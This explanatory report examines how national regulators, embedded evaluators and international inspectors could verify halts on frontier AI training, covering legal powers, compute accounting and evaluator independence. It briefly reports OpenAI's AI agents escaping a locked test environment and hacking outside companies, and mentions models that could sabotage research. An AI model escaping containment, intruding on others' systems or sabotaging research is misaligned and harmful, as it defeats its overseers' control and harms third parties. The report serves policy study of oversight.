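# National Regulators and International Inspectors as Verifiers of AI Training Halts

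## What a training halt is and who could verify it

A training halt is a stop to specified kinds of AI training. It can apply to one company or to all of them, and it can come from a law or from a company's own decision. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, and in the field "compute" can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation they do. A halt is worth little to outsiders unless someone can confirm it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules, "typically by detecting violations". How hard verification is depends on what has to stop and who needs to be convinced.

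### How companies make a frontier model, and what a halt could forbid

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. A company first collects and cleans data. In pre-training, a single large run, the model learns general patterns from an enormous dataset. Post-training then improves the model in shorter runs, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers. Afterward the company runs the model for users, which is called inference and normally leaves the weights unchanged. Throughout, researchers run experiments to find better methods for the next model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that these steps often overlap in practice and that pre-training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute.

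The simplest halt forbids very large training runs. The most detailed text for one is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours a long worldwide halt and has produced much of the detailed work on how to verify one. The treaty sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is below existing practice, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters would rather limit a model's abilities than the amount of computation used to train it, but nobody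 can reliably predict those abilities before training.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would reach a limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, 10²³ in about ten weeks and 10²⁴ in two years.

A ban on large first runs would still let companies improve the models they already have. This is a serious gap because gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues would cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, below the limit for first runs, and would count any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The developers of many of these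 models have published the weights, so no government can recall them, and Scher and colleagues aim only to prevent large modifications. Even that would be hard to enforce fully, because their draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. By the arithmetic above, a violator with one such cluster could reach the post-training limit in ten weeks.

Research is the hardest stage to write a rule for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, finds that final training runs account for only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, so stopping the final run alone would let most of that activity continue. Better methods also weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after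 two years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took nine times as much. They conclude that a lasting halt has to cover research as well, though they acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

A research ban may be hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs enough chips to be noticed. Scher also expects the law alone to reduce research, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Scher calls this informal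 estimate speculative, and it assumes credible enforcement.

Most halt proposals allow inference so that people can go on using existing models. The verifier must therefore tell training from inference on the same chips. The distinction will also become less clear as AI systems take over more of the research. A company could then break a research ban by running a finished model to find better training methods.

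### Who has to be convinced

When one company halts training, it needs to convince its own government and public. The government has legal authority over the company, so officials can demand its records, enter its buildings and fine it. Scher describes established developers as highly competent but "generally law-abiding". A company may still hide work, or a regulator may lack the staff to find it.

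In a worldwide halt, rival states doubt each other's compliance, and the suspected violator may be a government. Scher's list of possible violators begins with a secret national project that is skilled at security and has data centres unknown to inspectors. Scher and colleagues predict that the American and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips. Beijing would treat an American regulator's statement that American companies had stopped training as a claim from an interested party. Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the same methods apply to national and worldwide halts. However, a state can tamper with hardware, brief witnesses and keep inspectors out in ways that a company cannot.

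A halt across all the companies of one country falls between these cases. National law could verify it, but its value depends on how far behind foreign competitors are. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes domestic legislation to slow it down. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international deal is likely necessary.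 If Amodei is right, national regulators could do most of the verifying for now. If Lifland is right, someone has to inspect Chinese sites for the United States and American sites for China.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, calls for a slowdown came mostly from academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. It acknowledged that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this was not "a genuine call to slow down". On 21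 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

A week later employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter's page lists 1,171 signatories, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count.

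The letter's signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option to pause, with a third party to support it. In September, Amodei (2026) made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where pacing means giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, and "does not mean halting model training". Still, a government that wanted to verify a halt would need many of the tools that the signatories describe as missing. Companies have also begun to announce their own stops, such as the training delay at Anthropic that Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and outsiders have to decide how to interpret these announcements.

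### The possible verifiers

A national regulator is a public authority that checks companies under its own country's law. These checks can be close. For example, Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But no comparable law requires a foreign government to believe what the inspectors report.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei proposes them for every frontier company, names the testing organisation METR as an example, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, so they would be well placed to notice a training run that should not be happening. Where no law requires their presence, they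 need the company's permission to stay.

International inspectors check sites in a country on behalf of other states, and some of them work directly for a treaty partner. Under the American–Soviet treaties on intermediate-range missiles (1987) and strategic arms (1991), the two sides inspected each other. The 1991 treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea in their draft, under which American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at the site and would both have to give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP began.

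Other international inspectors work for agencies that serve many states, and two of these agencies come up repeatedly in the debate over AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons by inspecting the sites that member states declare and confirming that they destroy their stocks. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site in another member state, though none has yet done so.

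Intelligence services can monitor a country without its consent. They use satellites, intercepted signals and similar methods, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. Treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 protected these methods by forbidding each side to interfere with them. AI gives intelligence services less to observe than missiles did. According to Scher, data centres and chips are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

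### The tasks, in order

Whoever does the verifying, the work falls into seven tasks, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

1. **Define the ban.** Someone has to state what is forbidden in terms that an inspector can measure, and then keep the definition current. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical agency change the limits at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.
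2. **Obtain declarations.** A declaration is a formal statement by a company or state of the chips, sites and activities it has. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the sixteen-chip line, with the location, type and number of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and requires an update at least every 90 days.
3. **Confirm that known sites have stopped.** Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with no new technology. Showing what the chips are calculating is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of accounting in which a data centre logs its jobs, a verifier re-runs some of them to test the log, and the centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, separates methods that catch a forbidden job while it is running from audits that expose a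 false declaration afterwards.
4. **Check research and smaller training.** This means reading code, examining training data and interviewing researchers, because a small experiment may look like any other use of a few chips.
5. **Search for undeclared work.** The verifier looks for chips, sites and people missing from the declarations, with help from intelligence, purchase records and whistleblowers.
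6. **Establish a breach.** A suspicion has to become a finding that others will act on. Scher and colleagues shorten this step with a presumption: they would treat unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so that nobody has to prove what the developer intended.
7. **Penalise the breach, or certify a restart.** If the verifier finds a violation, someone must impose a cost. If the halt has served its purpose, someone must confirm that the conditions for resuming are met, or the first company to resume will look like a cheat.

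Inspectors have long distinguished between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, which inspectors can test by visiting known sites. It is complete if it leaves nothing out, and testing this requires searching undeclared places. A clean report, in which the verifier states that it found no breach, may rest on a thorough check of correctness and almost no check of completeness.

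### Five tests of a credible verifier

A verifier first needs the legal power to demand records, enter buildings and question staff, backed by penalties for refusal. A national regulator can have these powers only in its own country, and foreign inspectors have only the rights the host state grants them. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could issue search warrants, which would guard against both lax self-policing and foreign overreach.

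Verifying a training halt in the near future would depend heavily on physical access to data centres, though such access may matter less later. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of development, but that visits to data centres could often replace them. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected it to take another two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use, even if a capable state tried to interfere.

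Technical skill is scarce. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance the frontier, and many of them work for the companies that a verifier would be checking. Hiring them gives the verifier the knowledge it needs but makes it harder to meet the next requirement, independence from the party under inspection. Independence depends on who pays the verifier, who appoints it and who can dismiss it. An evaluator that a company can dismiss is less independent, however good its work. A regulator may be fully independent of the companies and still answer to a government that has its own reasons to want training to continue.

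The last test is whether those who must rely on a verifier's findings accept them. Even an independent verifier can fail it. American intelligence on a Chinese data centre is independent of the Chinese government, yet a third country may discount it if the United States will not show the evidence. Scher and colleagues try to secure acceptance by giving the United States and China their own inspectors and a veto over the common agency's decisions, but this would let either country obstruct the agency. Their governing council must approve challenge inspections and acts only by consensus, so on the wording of that article a government could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

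## Stopping one company under national law

A government can make a company on its own territory stop training without negotiating access with a rival state, but it needs a law that permits the order, evidence that the company has obeyed, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. In late 2026, governments were best equipped to gather evidence. They could demand documents and testimony from AI companies, but none of the main AI laws let an authority order training to stop.

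### The order and its legal basis

A halt order must describe the forbidden activity precisely enough for a court to tell whether the company has violated the order. It must also rest on a statute, because otherwise the company can ask a judge to suspend it.

American federal law offers no clear basis for ordering a company to stop training. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. According to a commentary in the online law journal Just Security, a mandatory permit scheme would have needed an existing or new statute, and without one courts would have blocked it at once. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the government could make American companies slow down today "with essentially no further preparation". They may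 be right about the practical work, but the legal obstacle is larger.

Emergency statutes are the obvious substitutes, but the two likely ones are poorly suited to stopping a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions with a foreign connection during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, and judges may be just as wary of using it to stop domestic research. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to steer industry toward military needs. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but his order did not forbid those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

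A company could also challenge a halt on free speech grounds. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but he would build protections for speech into any licensing scheme regardless. An order that only forbids certain uses of chips would probably be easier to defend than one that forbids publishing weights or research.

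### The June export-control order

The government did act against one company in June 2026, though it targeted access to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone.

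Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the legal grounds. The Commerce Department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

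Companies were used to such letters about chip shipments, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

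So an agency relying on a disputed reading of an old statute shut down two frontier models within a day and kept them from the general public for more than two weeks. The shutdown was easy to verify, because any customer could try to log in and see that the models were gone. A training halt has no such outward sign, and nothing in the reported terms of the letter stopped Anthropic from training a successor. The letter might have slowed that work by barring foreign researchers from using the two models, but only as a side effect.

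### Collecting the evidence

If a court upholds a halt order, the regulator next sends the company a notice to preserve records. These would include the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, saved copies of partly trained models, the history of the code, electricity readings and staff messages. The notice protects evidence that later steps depend on, though it proves nothing by itself. Under American law, anyone who destroys records in order to impede a federal investigation can go to prison for up to twenty years. The notice is little help if the company never kept the logs, or if its systems had already deleted them. It also warns a violator that an investigation has begun. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, and the Justice Department had to clarify that the duty to preserve covers disappearing messages. A halt law could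 avoid many of these problems by specifying in advance which logs a company must keep and for how long.

Next the regulator compels the company to hand over documents. The FTC did this on 14 October 2026, when it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. In each subpoena, which ran to more than 50 pages, the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. State governments can also issue subpoenas, and several had sent them to OpenAI in June over the safety of its users, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

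Documents can show what a company planned, budgeted and recorded. If the job logs show idle chips while the electricity bill shows a full load, one of the two is wrong. But the company's lawyers search for the documents, and a regulator who does not know a project's name may not know to ask about it. If a company refuses an FTC demand, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it, which takes time and may be too slow for a halt.

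The FTC's authority is also limited to unfair or deceptive practices that may harm consumers, and training a large model is not in itself unfair or deceptive. The agency would have a better case if a company publicly promised to stop training, attracted customers with the promise and secretly carried on. The false promise might also mislead investors, and securities law would apply once the company had sold shares to the public. These laws give a voluntary halt some legal force, but only against deception, and a company that openly announced it was resuming training would not have deceived anyone.

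Inspectors who enter a company's premises can compare its documents with its machines, count chips, copy logs directly and see whether equipment has moved. American inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace-safety inspections, but it let judges issue warrants based on a general inspection plan, without suspicion of a particular offence. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, including firearms dealing and mining, but not for AI. A visit mainly shows what is at one site on one day. Engineers can stop a job remotely before inspectors get inside, and a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model or serving one to users.

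Sworn testimony can fill gaps in the logs. An engineer can explain what a project's code name meant or why a job ran for three weeks. The most useful witnesses are probably the people who schedule the chips, since a large run needs their help. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and that, according to its spokesperson, individuals at other AI companies had received demands too. Under American law, employees may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, but a corporation has no such privilege and cannot withhold its records on that ground. Other employees may know little, because a company hiding a run would tell few people about it.

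Whistleblowers can tell a regulator what to ask for. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids companies to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It may not cover a data-centre technician who notices a secret run. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, so the technician would have better protection if the halt were a legal order than if it were a promise. Even protected staff may stay silent out of loyalty or because they own shares in the company, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance.

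Cloud and chip suppliers hold records that the company under investigation cannot edit. Their invoices show how many chips it bought or rented, and when. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed building on the Biden-era reporting rules so that auditors of the largest data centres would receive regular, anonymised reports of how much the centres' chips were used. Under this proposal, companies would have to stop any run they had not announced to the government beforehand.

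An invoice does not show what the chips calculated, and companies that own their data centres leave fewer outside records. Some suppliers are also partners of the companies they supply. In 2024 the FTC compelled Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. A cloud provider with a large stake in a developer has a reason to protect it, so a regulator should compare the provider's records with those of the chip manufacturer and the electricity company.

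### Penalties

A regulator that finds a breach can fine the company, ask a court for an injunction or refer individuals for prosecution. Fines deter a breach only if they are large compared with what the company gains from it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, roughly the price of 32 H100 chips in 2025. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

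An injunction suits a halt better because it orders the company to stop, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt. It still comes too late if the company has finished the run, since the new weights already exist. The FTC dealt with a similar problem in a 2021 settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete the models it had built from users' pictures. A halt law could likewise make a violator delete the weights, though the regulator would then have to check that nobody had kept a copy.

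The people who make a company's decisions can be prosecuted personally. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on a material matter can bring five years in prison, and this law already covers AI companies. Proving that the speaker knew the statement was false is difficult. An executive who writes that the company has "paused frontier training" can later argue about what "frontier" meant. A signed statement that no job above 10²³ FLOP ran between two dates is harder to explain away, so a regulator should insist on precise figures and a named signatory from the start.

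### What existing AI laws allow

The table sets out the main AI rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rules | Can an authority order training to stop? | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | No express power | Demand information, test a model, require its withdrawal from the market, fine the provider |
| California's SB 53 | No | Require published safety plans, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
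| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | Require safety plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI services | No express power | Require security assessments, ask about training data, suspend a public service |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Test models by agreement with companies |

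The European powers are the strongest of these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a model's provider. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that ignore them.

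The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so officials may hear about a large training run before it ends. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A lawyer might argue that reducing a serious risk under Article 93 could mean pausing further training of a model already on sale, though the text may not support that reading. These articles also give the Commission no right to enter premises, whereas its competition officials can enter the offices of a suspected cartel member unannounced and seal its records.

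SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes them liable if they fail to follow it. If a company promises in its framework to stop training when a model reaches some dangerous ability, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company breaks that promise. The weakness is that the company writes the framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. New York's law takes a similar approach. It requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks.

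China's measures apply to services offered to the public and exclude internal research and development, so a Chinese company could train a model for years without coming under them. The Chinese government would hardly need them to stop a company, though. In November 2020 regulators summoned the founder of the payments company Ant Group, and a day later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's record share sale. A government with this much informal power can probably halt a company faster than an American agency can. But foreigners would have no public order, court file or appeal from which to learn what it had done.

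Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department. It has tested many frontier models, but only because companies let it. No statute obliges companies to answer its questions.

Even most proposals for tougher laws focus on release. In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for a government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the company's ideas for regulation went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Yet a company could obey such a law and keep training models for its own use, including for AI research. Belfield's plan goes further by requiring companies first to give notice of a large run, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to wait for a regulator's approval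 before starting. A regulator with that power could halt new runs by refusing to approve any.

### Four designs for slowing American companies

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project in August 2026, offer more detailed options for what Congress or an agency might order. They call the options tentative and say they spent less than a week on them. The options differ most in what an auditor would have to measure.

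The simplest rule is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would effectively halt training. The auditor needs to know how many chips the company controls and whether each is serving customers. The auditor does not have to judge the purpose of any experiment, because there should be no experiments. The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule would also stop safety research that needs chips. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap.

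A milder rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for external inference and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. An auditor would have trouble deciding whether research makes models safer or merely more capable, so the proposal would instead require the company to publish all code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. The company would gain little by disguising ordinary research as safety work if competitors could read it the next day. The government would also measure how fast models were improving, perhaps with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

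A third proposal would let companies use AI models in their own research only if the models had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and to delay the point at which models can sabotage the research. An auditor would need the date each model finished training and a record of which models the researchers used. Post-training could make that date contentious, so the rule has to specify whether a small update to a ten-month-old model restarts the nine months. Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either the minimum shares or the age limit, but not both.

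For the long term, Lifland and colleagues prefer a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk a month, with independent assessors judging each company. Companies could then advance when they had a good case that it was safe. But the assessors would have to estimate the risk, because meters and logs don't record it. Two competent assessors could estimate the same company's risk at 0.2 and 5 per cent. A steady 1 per cent a month also adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, so the example ceiling is less strict than it may sound. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this design is the most exposed to an incompetent or malicious government because the assessments are subjective.

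Ranking the four options by ease of verification nearly reverses the order of preference. The full pause is the easiest to check and the risk ceiling by far the hardest. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would attach a trigger to a rule on compute. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and talent to other uses, such as inference. This avoids the drawbacks of an early halt, but someone then has to verify that a company has not crossed the threshold.

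### A worked compute-share check

A United Nations (2025) brief lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Suppose a company subject to the rule of 70 and 25 per cent declares 500,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. In a 30-day month they provide 500,000 × 720 = 360 million chip-hours. The company reports that it has met both minimums. The auditor then compares its figures with customers' bills and measures, on a sample of chips, how long it takes to produce the text those customers bought.

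| Use of compute | Rule (million chip-hours) | Company's declaration | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | At least 252 (70%) | 255 (70.8%) | 235 (65.3%) |
| Published safety research | At least 90 (25%) | 90 (25%) | 90 (25%) |
| Everything else | At most 18 (5%) | 15 (4.2%) | 15 (4.2%) |
| Unexplained | 0 | 0 | 20 (5.6%) |

The company has overstated the chip time its customers needed by about 9 per cent, which leaves 20 million chip-hours unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is enough for 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or in principle enough to train 24 models the size of DeepSeek-V3. The auditor has not proved that the company trained any, since the chips may have been idle or broken, but the company would have to show from its logs that they were.

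The total matters as much as the shares. If the company also rented 50,000 chips from a cloud provider and did not declare them, its real total would be 396 million chip-hours. External inference would then be only 64 per cent, even if the company had reported honestly on every chip it declared. An auditor who worked only from the company's own inventory would miss the rented chips. Invoices from cloud and chip suppliers would show them, unless the supplier was hiding them too.

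Some customers may not be independent of the developer either. A developer could sell inference to a friendly company that uses the answers to train a new model. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between inference for outside users and inference that is part of a training programme within the company. The chips do similar work in both cases, so the auditor has to track where the output goes as well as count the hours of chip use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to produce a final system, partly to close loopholes in which one model is trained on another's answers.

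The 5 per cent share that the law allows this company comes to 18 million chip-hours a month, or about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 65 times the largest run that the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would allow. Such a rule can slow a very large company's training but cannot stop it. An auditor also cannot confirm a complete halt from shares alone, because an error of 1 per cent in this company's accounts would hide 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13 times the treaty's limit. To confirm a complete halt, the regulator would need to see records of individual jobs or see that the chips are switched off.

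### Where national power weakens

The first difficulty is secrecy. In early August, the Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies saw from the June order against Anthropic what could happen to them. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the arrangement as a de facto licensing regime.

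Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The government may have good reasons to hide the details of tests that involve hacking or weapons. But if it used the same process to verify a halt, the public would have to accept its conclusion without knowing what officials had looked for. The testing staff may also lack independence from politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division, to report to it informally.

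Regulators also depend on the companies for expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified this problem in a proposed federal framework that would require government testing before release. The testing centre could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The testing would therefore matter only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. A halt would demand more of the same staff, who would have to understand the company's chips, code and research plans well enough to notice what was missing. If they could not, they would have to rely on the company to explain its own records. Voluntary schemes, such as the White House accord under which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, add expertise but no legal power.

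Governments that want to lead in AI have a further reason to overlook violations of a halt. The Center for American Progress quotes Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". A regulator under such a president could enforce a halt strictly against one company and leniently against another that the government saw as a national asset. The possibility of favouritism is already part of the American debate. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny, and Curi thought the administration's focus on the company appeared to support this. Published criteria and the right to appeal would reduce the danger, but they would help less if every official involved believed that a halt meant losing to China.

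National law is weakest when the state does the training. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and American states have little power over a federal laboratory. Belfield's paper includes a plan for the United States and its allies to train frontier models in partnership with companies. Such a project might be easier to secure than several private ones, but its regulator would be inspecting its own government. Subpoenas and fines do little when the same leaders control both the investigator and the laboratory. Some employees might still notice a forbidden run, but if the project were classified, telling anyone outside it could be a crime.

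## Outside evaluators working inside a company

A regulator who relies on subpoenas usually has to wait weeks or months to learn what a company did. An embedded evaluator works inside the company while training goes on. During a halt, the evaluator could open the software that assigns jobs to chips, see a large run start, and ask the engineer responsible about it the same afternoon. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such access lets evaluators watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees.

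Employee-level access may still be too narrow to verify a halt. Companies can restrict a sensitive project to a small group, so an evaluator with ordinary permissions could work there for months without finding a secret training run. The agreement would have to list the systems the evaluator may open: the job logs of every cluster, the accounts with cloud providers, and the storage that holds saved copies of partly trained models.

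### Who sets the terms

So far, Anthropic has chosen its own evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit testing organisation that Amodei had named as an example. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, puts the METR team at six people.

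METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", which are units of model output that the companies normally sell. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when it announced this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A paid contract is hard to reconcile with that standard, even for a firm with as many other clients as Accenture.

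Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The terms of METR's published work varied a good deal within three weeks:

| METR's work | What METR relied on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | The internal report alone | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
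| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
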